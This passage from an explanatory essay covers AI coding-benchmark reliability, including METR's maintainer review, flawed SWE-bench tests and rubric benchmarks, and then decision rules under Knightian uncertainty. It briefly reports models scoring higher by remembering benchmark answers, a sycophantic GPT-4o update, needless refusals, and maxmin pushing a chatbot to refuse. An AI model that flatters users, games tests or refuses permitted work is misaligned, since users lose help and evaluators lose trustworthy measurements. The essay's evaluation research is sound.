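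Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR treated this figure as the ceiling and divided every model's merge rate by it, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. The automated scores were 34.9 points higher than the maintainers' before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it, with a standard error of 2.7. By this estimate, about ten points of the raw gap came from noisy or strict reviewing, and the rest came from flaws in the AI code that the tests missed. About half of the submissions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

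The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI code as often as good human code. It also has its own sampling error, which METR left out of its intervals. With 47 solutions, the standard error of the 68% is 6.8 points, so moving it up or down by one standard error would change the adjusted rate from 50% to 45% or 56%. This sampling error is too small to explain the gap.

METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might fix many of the problems. Newer models might also do better, but a higher score on the same automated tests wouldn't be enough to show it.

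### When the tests are wrong in both directions

Automated tests can also penalize things that don't matter. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention, in one case a function called `get_annotation`. Others checked for additional features that the description had left out.

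The faulty problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark. By comparison, the 95% margin on the best score at the time, 80.9%, was about 3.4 points. METR's maintainers had found that the tests wrongly rejected working code for only 1 of 27 problems, but the sample was so small that the 95% interval extends to about 19%. The audits also measured slightly different things, so both could be right.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original solution or exact problem details for some tasks. A model could therefore score higher by remembering an answer, including a function name it had no other way to know.

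OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests were again too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

*FrontierCode* is an attempt to score the maintainers' standard directly. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, developed it with more than 20 open-source maintainers and reports 40 hours of work per task in *Introducing FrontierCode*. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark combines hidden tests with a rubric of grading criteria written by maintainers. The rubric covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed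 them. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced stricter criteria for correctness and design, with more emphasis on thoroughness. All six models in the comparison scored lower on it than on version 1.1.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
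| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

SWE-2 fell from third place to last after both the rubric and the tasks changed. The old rubric may have missed something SWE-2 does badly, but the new tasks could also explain the drop. Their reference solutions modify 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average. To isolate the effect of the new criteria, Cognition could grade the old solutions again with the new rubric. Any solution that then failed would have a fault that version 1.1 didn't score.

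### Finding criteria that a rubric leaves out

A rubric can include considerations that are hard to test automatically, but a grader who follows it strictly will ignore anything it leaves out. METR warned in its 2025 study that its five types of problem covered only the most obvious faults, so a submission with none of them might still not be good enough.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes and similar bodies from ten governments, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. The document points out that automated grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. It recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample and refining rubrics after looking at early outputs.

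If people doing the second check fill in the same rubric as the machine, the comparison shows only whether the machine applies the listed criteria correctly. In the two-reply example, the people and the machine could both give Reply A full marks. If people instead give an overall verdict and explain it before they see the rubric, a reply that passes the rubric but is rejected by a person may point to a missing criterion.

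We can calculate how many replies people would need to read. Suppose an unlisted problem occurs in a share f of replies, and a reviewer notices it with probability d when it does. The chance of catching it at least once in m replies is

1 − (1 − f × d)ᵐ

If 2% of replies give out an address and reviewers object to half of those replies, a review of 300 replies has a 95% chance of producing at least one objection. If they object to only 5% of them, the chance falls to 26%. Developers can't know how often reviewers would object to a problem the developers haven't thought of. They could roughly estimate this rate by planting replies with a known fault, leaving that fault out of the reviewers' instructions, and counting how many reviewers mention it.

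### Stress-testing a written specification

Some developers publish a model specification, a document that describes how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looks for faults in these documents by comparing how different models respond to test scenarios. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), these scenarios force a choice between values, and strong disagreement between models predicts an underlying problem in the specification.

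The researchers tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. In scenarios where models disagreed strongly, it was 5 to 13 times as common for all five to violate the specification. In some of these scenarios, the specification's principles conflicted directly, so a model could not follow one without breaking another.

In other scenarios, models responded very differently, but every response complied with the specification. This comes closer to revealing an omission, because the specification gave no reason to prefer one response over another. Suppose a specification requires helpful answers but doesn't mention people outside the conversation. If one model gives out the colleague's address and another refuses, someone reading both replies might notice that the specification doesn't cover privacy.

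The method can therefore find a consideration that the specification doesn't list, but only if a scenario raises it and the models respond differently. If every model gives out the address, there is no disagreement to investigate. A person also has to work out why models disagree, since the cause may be a vague word or one model refusing too often. The researchers found many unnecessary refusals this way. A model's judgment of compliance isn't conclusive either, because three leading models agreed only moderately about which responses complied.

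### Open-ended review by people

When people use a system without following a fixed scoring sheet, they can object to anything they notice. NIST's ARIA programme combines ordinary model tests with red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures, and field tests under realistic conditions. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Przybocki argues that red-teaming and field tests can reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time".

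This is the most direct way to find an unlisted consideration, although Przybocki describes what such tests can do, not how often they succeed. Results depend on who takes part. A user who receives a colleague's home address may be delighted with the answer, but the colleague never sees the conversation. Developers will hear objections like the colleague's only if they include people in that position among the reviewers.

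The audit of SWE-Bench Pro allows a limited comparison between people and AI reviewers. Experienced engineers named tests that checked too little as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for a process that relied mainly on AI agents. "Checks too little" was already on the list of faults, but the reviewers still had to work out what each test had missed. A general category like this can lead people to look for omissions without specifying what is missing. The engineers were also more likely overall to call a task broken, so some of the extra omissions they reported may not have been real.

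Finding a problem doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. OpenAI, for example, released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts. A few testers' objections also can't show how common a problem is. They are more useful as a reason to define a new criterion and measure it on a proper sample.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A small test may miss a problem that appears among billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk from each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces a chosen behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They found that the largest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set, so developers can extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment.

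Suppose the largest elicitation probability is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the trend continues, the riskiest of 10 million queries will produce the behaviour about 10% of the time. The rule of three uses only the number of trials and the fact that none failed, while this method also uses how close each query came to failing. In tests, forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had evaluated.

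The method only estimates the risk of a behaviour that someone has already named. A forecast about chemical synthesis contains no information about whether a model will reveal home addresses. If reviewers discover that privacy problem, however, developers can use the method to estimate how badly the model might respond to the worst queries after release.

### Reporting the two kinds of doubt separately

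Readers of evaluation results often can't tell what a score leaves out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 published results from 635 benchmarks. For the typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation it looked for was available. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers could rarely compare independent measurements.

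A general paragraph about limitations isn't enough. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) found that nine of ten alignment papers substantively discussed limitations or remaining risk. But in a separate audit of eight papers, scores for structured accounts of uncertainty were close to zero. Navaie recommends that researchers state bluntly the conditions under which a result holds and keep a register of uncertainties that they update as evidence arrives. Bean and colleagues and the International Network both ask evaluators to state which aspects of the construct they excluded.

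These recommendations suggest the following procedure:

1. State the claim, what counts as a failure, and where the prompts came from.
2. Report the score with an interval suited to the sample. Count related prompts as a group, and give an upper limit if there were no failures.
3. List the considerations that the evaluators know about but didn't score.
4. Describe the search for unlisted considerations, including who reviewed the outputs, how many they read without a rubric, and what they objected to.
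5. If the search produces a new criterion, grade the saved outputs again and report the old and new results together.

For the chatbot in the two-reply example, the report might look like this:

| Entry | What the developers report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot answers requests for contact details helpfully |
| Sampling error | No unhelpful replies to 1,000 independent prompts, so the rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence |
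| Known but not scored | Whether the contact details are up to date, and replies in languages other than English |
| Search for omissions | Five reviewers, including two whose own details are online, read 300 replies without a rubric and objected to six that gave home addresses |
| Result after adding privacy | 20 of the 1,000 saved replies gave a home address, or 2.0%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 3.1% |

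The developers shouldn't combine the second and fourth entries into one wider error bar. Raising the limit on unhelpful replies from 0.3% to 3% would express more doubt about helpfulness, but it wouldn't account for an undiscovered problem of another kind. To include such a problem in a margin of error, they would need to know how likely it was and how much harm it would do.

More prompts would narrow the interval in the last entry, because privacy is now a listed criterion. The developers should still keep the fourth entry open, since the reviewers who noticed the addresses may have missed something else.

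## Choosing when the possibilities are known but their probabilities are not

Once reviewers have objected to the home addresses, the developers know that privacy matters, but they still have to decide how much. In the two-reply example, suppose they agree that w, the weight on privacy, lies between 0 and 1 but have no basis for saying which values are more likely. Reply A is then worth 8 − 5w, which ranges from 3 to 8, and Reply B is worth 7.

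The standard advice is to maximize expected utility, which means choosing the option with the highest average value. This requires only the mean of w, and A is the better choice if the mean is below 0.2. But one developer might guess a mean of 0.1 and another 0.5, so they would choose different replies. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that don't require a single set of probabilities.

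### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty, though everyday speech calls both "risk". In his terms, people face risk when they know how outcomes are distributed in a group of similar cases. For example, an insurer can't tell which houses will burn down but can predict roughly how many. People face uncertainty when they don't know the distribution, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. The developers can treat their chatbot giving out addresses as a risk because they can count how often it happens. But they can't work out how much weight privacy deserves by counting, because that weight isn't a frequency.

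Knight conceded that the distinction makes no difference to how people act in a single case, because they form an estimate and treat it like any other probability. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an experiment that suggests otherwise. Urn I contains 100 balls, red and black in an unknown ratio, and Urn II contains 50 of each colour. A player bets on a colour and wins $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn, but for both colours they would rather bet on Urn II than on Urn I.

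No probabilities can explain both preferences. The first implies that the chance of drawing red from Urn I is below 50%, and the second implies the same for black, but the two chances must add up to 100%. The preferences therefore violate the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a rational person acts as if every event had a probability.

Ellsberg gathered most of the responses informally, though a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman gave similar results. Some people were indifferent between the urns, and a small minority preferred the unknown one. These results are good evidence that many people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones, but not that they should. Ellsberg mentions that his colleague Howard Raiffa was inclined to conclude that people need more practice in following the axioms.

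### Rules that work without a single set of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, replace the single probability distribution with a set C. Such a set is now often called a credal set, and it normally includes every mixture of its members. An option's value is its expected utility under the least favourable member:

value = minimum over p in C of E_p[utility]

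The maxmin rule picks the option with the highest worst-case expected value. If the chance of red in Urn I could be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour is worth $40 in the worst case, compared with $50 for a bet on Urn II. The rule therefore favours Urn II for either colour, as most people did.

The rule follows from a set of axioms that includes a weaker version of a standard one. The standard axiom requires that anyone who prefers f to g also prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h pays the same whatever happens, because mixing with anything else can provide a hedge. For example, a bet on red from Urn I and a bet on black may each be worth only $40 in the worst case, but a player who tosses a fair coin to choose between them wins half the time whatever the urn contains.

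Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available. A scores 4 points lower than B if w is 1, and B scores 1 point lower than A if w is 0. The largest regret is 4 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks B. A chatbot that may randomize can reduce its largest expected regret to 0.8 by giving A 20% of the time.

In 2005, Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity model, which does use probabilities for the members of the set but gives extra weight to bad cases:

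value = Σ μ(p) × φ(E_p[utility])

Here μ(p) is the probability that p is the right model, and φ is a curve that flattens as utility rises, so a loss counts for more than an equal gain. Developers can choose how cautious to be, but they need the second-level probabilities μ, which may be just as hard to justify.

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control into economics. It starts from one reference model and uses the same kind of adversary as the effective reward of Hahami and colleagues, with a penalty parameter θ in place of β. If φ(x) = −e^(−x/θ), the smooth model gives the same ranking as robust control with μ as the reference distribution over w.

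Suppose the developers tentatively give w = 1 a probability of 15% and w = 0 the other 85%.

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 7.25 | 7 | A |
| Robust control, θ = 10 | 7.07 | 7 | A |
| Robust control, θ = 5 | 6.85 | 7 | B |
| Maxmin over all w from 0 to 1 | 3 | 7 | B |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 4 | 1 | B |

Maxmin and minimax regret agree here, but they can differ. If w could be at most 0.3, A's lowest value would be 6.5, so maxmin would still pick B. But A's largest regret would be 0.5 and B's would still be 1, so minimax regret would pick A.

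Regret also depends on which other options are available. Suppose Reply C scores 4 for helpfulness and 15 for privacy, perhaps because it helps the colleague remove the address from public websites. With w still at most 0.3, the largest regrets become 2 for A, 1.5 for B and 4 for C. The rule now selects B instead of A, even though the only change was to add C, which it does not select.

### Doubt between models and the fear that all are wrong

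Maxmin protects people only against the models in their set. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, deal separately with doubt about which model is right and with the fear that none of them is. Their rule allows the adversary to choose a distribution p outside the set Q of models, and charges for its distance from the nearest one:

value = minimum over p of [E_p[utility] + θ × minimum over q in Q of KL(p‖q)]

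This amounts to applying robust control to each model in Q and keeping the lowest result. If θ is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary within Q and the rule becomes maxmin. If Q contains only one model, the rule becomes ordinary robust control.

Suppose the developers score Reply A by its consequences. It is worth 8 if nobody misuses the address and −12 if somebody does, while B is still worth 7. The chance of misuse is 1% under one model and 4% under another. A's expected value is therefore 7.8 or 7.2, so maxmin picks A. With θ = 10, however, A's value falls to 5.7, and B is the better choice. The adversary does best by raising the chance of misuse to about 24%, far above either model's estimate.

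With θ = 50, A's value is 7.03 and A is again the better choice. The developers therefore have to decide how badly wrong their models might be, and they can't learn this from the models. As with the effective reward, the adversary can't introduce an outcome that every model rules out. If both models ruled out misuse, A would be worth 8 for any θ.

### How infra-Bayesianism updates a set

An agent that learns needs a way to update its credal set. A maxmin agent that uses the obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately, may abandon a good plan.

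An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the player wins a prize worth 1. Otherwise, the player learns that it isn't yellow, then bets on red or black and wins 1 for a correct guess.

A player who plans to bet on black will win if the ball is black or yellow, which has a probability of 2/3 whatever the proportions. A plan to bet on red wins only 1/3 of the time if there are no yellow balls. Under maxmin, the player therefore plans to bet on black. If the player then learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates each distribution separately, black has no chance of winning in the worst case, where there are no black balls, while red still has at least a 1/3 chance. The player therefore switches to red, even though the news was one of the two possibilities they had planned for.

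Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop around 2020, avoids this reversal. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe a version for problems with finitely many outcomes. Its basic object is an affine measure, which combines a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. If f gives the payoff for each possible history, the measure assigns it the value

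λ × E_μ[f] + b

A hypothesis is a set of such measures. Its lower expectation is the lowest expected value that any measure in the set assigns, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation.

When an observation rules out some histories, the agent removes them from μ but adds the value they would have had to the offset:

new offset = b + λ × (expected payoff from the histories ruled out)

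In the urn example, λ starts at 1 and the offset b at 0. After the player learns that the ball isn't yellow, b becomes the chance that it would have been yellow, since yellow paid 1. The remaining weights aren't scaled up separately for each measure.

| Possible urn | Weight on red | Weight on black | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No black balls | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
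| No yellow balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Lower expectation | | | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The player still bets on black, as planned. The offset matters because the two urns are bad for the player in different ways. If the urn has no black balls, a bet on black now loses, but the player had a good chance of winning on yellow.

After each update, the agent rescales the whole set so that a payoff of 0 has a lower expectation of 0 and a payoff of 1 has a lower expectation of 1. In this example, both conditions already hold. If the set contains only one measure, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

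Infra-Bayesian agents can also treat some uncertainties as ordinary probabilities. A classical mixture gives each hypothesis a weight and averages them. A Knightian mixture puts the hypotheses in one set without weights, so the worst one determines the value. Designers must therefore choose between these mixtures for each source of uncertainty.

### A test with two-armed bandits

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. It plays bandit games, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. The agent can store just the corners of an infinite set of measures, because only the corners can determine the lower expectation. When given a single measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test games.

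In another game, the first arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process may change both probabilities at every step. The agent always chooses the second arm because it guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, while the first guarantees only 0.3. The researchers compared this agent with Bayesian agents that were certain each probability was at a particular end of its range. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

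A third game shows the value of caution more clearly. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better-looking arm also occasionally gives a reward of −1,000, which never happens in a safe world. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was which, but not to whether the world was safe. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected loss compared with a player who knows everything.

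| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a well-informed Bayesian in mostly risky worlds and did far better than a badly misinformed one. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the well-informed Bayesian.

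The reported figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. Choosing the better-looking arm then gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 per round in a risky one. Ignoring what the agent might learn, that choice is worthwhile only if the chance of a risky world is below 4%. A Bayesian agent that put that chance at 10% would therefore also have been cautious. The experiment shows the danger of a confident wrong prior, but a vaguer prior might have prevented most of the damage.

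The games don't involve planning through a sequence of states, and Aryal and colleagues say that larger problems remain open. Their guarantees allow total regret to grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so they don't ensure that the agent improves with experience.

### Learning with partial descriptions

Better guarantees exist in theory. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies games in which each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set. An adversary picks a distribution from that set in every round, and the learner tries to find the arm with the best worst case. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends this to a wider class of problems.

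In this framework, a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can assign fairly good probabilities to the movement of objects but not to the behaviour of people. A conventional learner would need a hypothesis that gets both right, while a learner in this framework needs only a true statement of what people might do.

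They measure regret against the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis. For robust versions of two standard problems, they prove that total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds T. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and 100 times as many rounds cut it to about a tenth. But their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a special case where an efficient algorithm achieves this rate. In this case, each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the average outcome to the chosen arm, and the adversary may do anything that satisfies them. No learner can improve on the square-root rate here, apart from logarithmic factors. Several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so an efficient learner for them would also solve many problems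 that computer scientists believe are intractable.

A simpler algorithm in the same paper plays one arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. If the average falls outside its estimate of what is possible, it widens the estimate. It then chooses the arm with the best worst case under that estimate. Because the estimate starts out narrow, the algorithm is too optimistic at first and becomes more pessimistic only when the adversary's choices widen the estimate. It may never learn everything the adversary could do, but options the adversary never uses don't reduce the algorithm's reward.

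All these results take the reward function as given, so they offer no protection if it omits privacy.

### Soares's objections

In *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule* (2014), Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, argued against both maxmin and treating Knightian uncertainty as a separate category. His first objection is that maxmin doesn't ensure a good result in the worst case. It protects only against uncertainty that someone has labelled Knightian, and it allows risky gambles on ordinary probabilities.

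In a game that illustrates this, a player has Knightian uncertainty about which of two boxes they face and must open drawer A or drawer B. Drawer B pays $2 or $10, depending on the box. In the worse box, drawer A loses $1,000 in 99% of cases and wins, say, $100,000 in the other 1%, for an average payoff of $10. Most people would presumably open drawer B, but maxmin recommends drawer A because its average payoff in the worse box is higher.

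Soares argues that caution belongs in the utilities. Someone may refuse a bet that loses $898 on one face of a thousand-sided die, even if it pays slightly more on average than a safer option. An expected-utility maximizer can refuse it too, because losing $898 hurts more than a few extra dollars help. Once the utilities include every such effect, a special rule for caution adds nothing.

In another example, a tennis match is already over, and someone knows only that the probability that Anabel won is now either 0% or 100%. If their uncertainty about which is Knightian, maxmin requires them to refuse a bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one in their favour. Soares also objects that maxmin agents must "play defensively forever", however favourable their circumstances. These objections rest on the view that uncertainty belongs to the person and not to the world. People can be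 unsure of their own probabilities, expect them to change and look for more information without having a second, Knightian kind of uncertainty.

Soares still considers maxmin a useful rule of thumb for people, who tend to be overconfident and rarely know their exact utilities. The second reason also applies to AI developers, because a specification gap means the utilities are wrong. If developers don't know how much privacy is worth, they can't rely on utilities to make an AI cautious about it.

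The tennis example is a weaker objection if the bettor can choose which player to back. Tossing a fair coin to make that choice gives a 50% chance of winning the bet, whoever wins the match. A $1 bet at a billion to one is then worth about half a billion dollars on average, and the bettor would accept it under the rule Gilboa and Schmeidler propose. Ellsberg had already noted that people might randomize their choices this way. The objection still holds if the bookmaker offers a bet on only one player.

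Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) agree in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* that maxmin may accept a known but severe risk. Their method therefore uses the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%, instead of the average of all outcomes, and guards against the least favourable distribution in a credal set. It would avoid drawer A, whose worst 5% of outcomes are all losses of $1,000. Soares could reply that a correct utility for losing $1,000 would have the same effect, so their disagreement is partly about whether developers can specify such utilities correctly.

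Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) defend the separate category directly in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, arguing that a single distribution can't fully express ignorance. Someone who draws from a complete deck gives the ace of spades a chance of 1 in 52. Someone who draws from an unknown deck, which may have missing or duplicate cards, might give the same figure with much less reason. Soares would say that the second person's estimate is more likely to change after seeing some cards, and that ordinary probability theory can represent this. Both sides accept that the two people differ, but they disagree about whether the difference should affect a bet placed now.

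### Is maxmin too cautious?

Whether a maxmin agent stays defensive forever depends on its hypotheses. In the game with changing probabilities, the infra-Bayesian agent never switches to the first arm, even if that arm yields more reward for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this behavior by arguing that an adversary might be luring the agent.

A learner with more specific hypotheses can do better. Appel and Kosoy observe that if several hypotheses are true of an environment, a low-regret learner eventually gets at least about as much reward as the most favourable one guarantees. For example, if the first arm always yields a reward at least 60% of the time, a learner that includes this hypothesis will eventually average a reward of at least about 0.6. If the environment later becomes hostile, the hypothesis is no longer true, and the learner is guaranteed only the reward that follows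 from a weaker one.

Excessive caution is harder to avoid when no feedback can narrow the set. Suppose that naming the colleague's employer also harms privacy slightly, so that Reply B scores −1 for privacy, and that w could be as high as 10. The worst-case values are then −42 for A and −3 for B. Refusing to answer scores 0, so maxmin picks the refusal. If the range for w is wide enough, maxmin rejects any reply that harms privacy even slightly.

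Minimax regret is less extreme because it also counts what is lost by refusing. Refusing has a maximum regret of 8, which occurs if privacy turns out not to matter. B's maximum regret is 3, so the rule picks B. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* similarly treats this kind of uncertainty as real and possibly relevant to artificial intelligence, but warns that trying to eliminate the worst case has serious problems.

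People seem to choose less cautiously than maxmin requires. Ellsberg concluded that they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than they estimate, without actually expecting the worst. The smooth model and robust control allow for this, but each requires choosing an additional number.

### How large should the set be?

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that if someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, those preferences determine the set uniquely, so in that sense the set isn't arbitrary. But the theorem derives the set from choices a person has already settled on, so it doesn't help developers who are still working out what to choose.

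Löhr and colleagues let the data determine the set. They keep every distribution whose likelihood is at least a fraction α of the best one's. For predictions about a new case, this gives

KL(best estimate‖p) ≤ ln(1/α) / (amount of similar training data)

The set is wide when the training data contains few similar cases and shrinks as more are added. In one experiment, a simulated car can take a long safe route or a shortcut through three hazardous places. The shortcut has a better average reward but leads to a crash on about 27% of drives. If the data contains crossings of a hazardous place but no crashes there, the best estimate of the crash probability is 0. With α = 5%, however, the set extends up to the limit from the exact version of the rule of three, which is 26% after 10 crossings.

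A risk-averse agent that used the credal set never crashed. An equally risk-averse agent that used the best estimate took the shortcut as long as the data contained no crashes. The set therefore protected the agent while data was scarce, and risk aversion protected it once the danger was well known. In tests with medical images, the method reduced the worst losses while lowering average performance only slightly, and it improved average performance when the images were badly corrupted.

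Developers still have to choose α, but they can check whether the choice matters. In the two-reply example, w could still be anywhere from 0 to 1 after more helpfulness ratings. Suppose the developers instead ask for overall comparisons and estimate w at 0.9 with a standard error of 0.2. With α = 5%, the set runs from about 0.41 to 1, and B is the better reply for every w in the set. The same holds for any α above about 0.2%.

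*Objective and Subjective Rationality* defines a choice as objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every distribution in the set. If the ranking depends on the distribution, the developers can still choose by maxmin, but the choice is then only subjectively rational. When w could be anywhere from 0 to 1, neither reply is objectively better, and the developers can defend B only by appealing to caution. To show that B is objectively better, they need only good evidence that w is at least 0.2, not an exact weight or a probability for each value.

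## Choosing when some considerations are not on the list

Every rule in the previous section starts from a list of what could matter. Suppose the reviewers never objected and none of the developers thought of privacy. The model then contains no w, so Reply A is worth 8 and Reply B is worth 7 under every distribution the developers consider. Maxmin, minimax regret, robust control and the infra-Bayesian agent all pick A. A also counts as the objectively rational choice, because no distribution in the set favours B.

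Decision theorists have studied two versions of this problem. A person may be unaware of something without suspecting it, or may suspect that something is missing but not know what.

### When a new possibility appears

Bayes' rule removes the possibilities that new evidence rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It can't add a possibility, and anything that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) propose a rule for when the list of possibilities grows.

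In Karni and Vierø's model, a state specifies the consequence of every available act. Two acts with two possible consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, while discovering a third act instead raises it to eight. Karni and Vierø prove that people who satisfy their axioms take probability from the old states proportionally, so the ratios between those states' probabilities don't change.

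Suppose the developers consider only what happens after Reply A and at first think of two outcomes. They then realize that someone might misuse the address.

| Outcome of Reply A | Value | Before | After, if misuse gets 2% | After, if misuse gets 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user reaches the colleague | 10 | 80% | 78.4% | 72% |
| The user doesn't reach the colleague | 0 | 20% | 19.6% | 18% |
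| Someone misuses the address | −12 | – | 2% | 10% |
| Average value of A | | 8 | 7.6 | 6 |

The first outcome remains four times as likely as the second. But the choice depends on the probability of misuse, and B is better if that probability is above 5%. The theory doesn't determine this probability. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's starting probabilities either.

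The ratios may also change if the discovery comes with other evidence. For example, the developers may learn about misuse from a complaint by the colleague, which suggests that the address was correct and makes the first outcome more likely relative to the second. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) separates the two steps and shows that the ratios stay fixed only when there is no ordinary evidence of this kind. Valenzuela-Stookey similarly extends the model to discoveries that rule out states people had thought possible.

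Another axiom is a bigger problem for specification gaps. It requires people to rank the known consequences in the same order before and after a discovery. Developers who had listed "the user gets the home address" and "the user gets the employer's name" as consequences, and preferred the first, would have to keep preferring it. The theory allows for the discovery of new outcomes, but someone who notices privacy for the first time has discovered a new reason to dislike a known outcome, and may well reverse that preference.

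### Searching for options nobody has found

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies an agent that knows it may have overlooked some actions. It adds an action called "explore" to a Markov decision process, the standard model in which an agent's actions earn rewards and move it between states. Exploring leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. D(j, t) is the probability that the t-th attempt succeeds if j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed.

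This probability can change during a search. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each spot they rule out. Someone looking for a mathematical proof may become less hopeful with each failure, because perhaps no proof exists. If each attempt is a random test, the probability stays constant.

Halpern and colleagues show that D(1, t) determines whether the agent can learn to act almost optimally, and how long this takes. If one action is missing, the probability of still not having found it after n attempts is

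(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, n))

| Chance of success on attempt t | Still missing after 100 attempts | Still missing after 1,000 attempts | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |

In the last case, the agent has a 50% chance of never finding the action, no matter how long it searches. Knowing how many actions exist would not help. When learning is possible, the researchers' algorithm succeeds even without that knowledge. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) applies the model to robots, which can make an enormous number of movements, only a few of which are useful.

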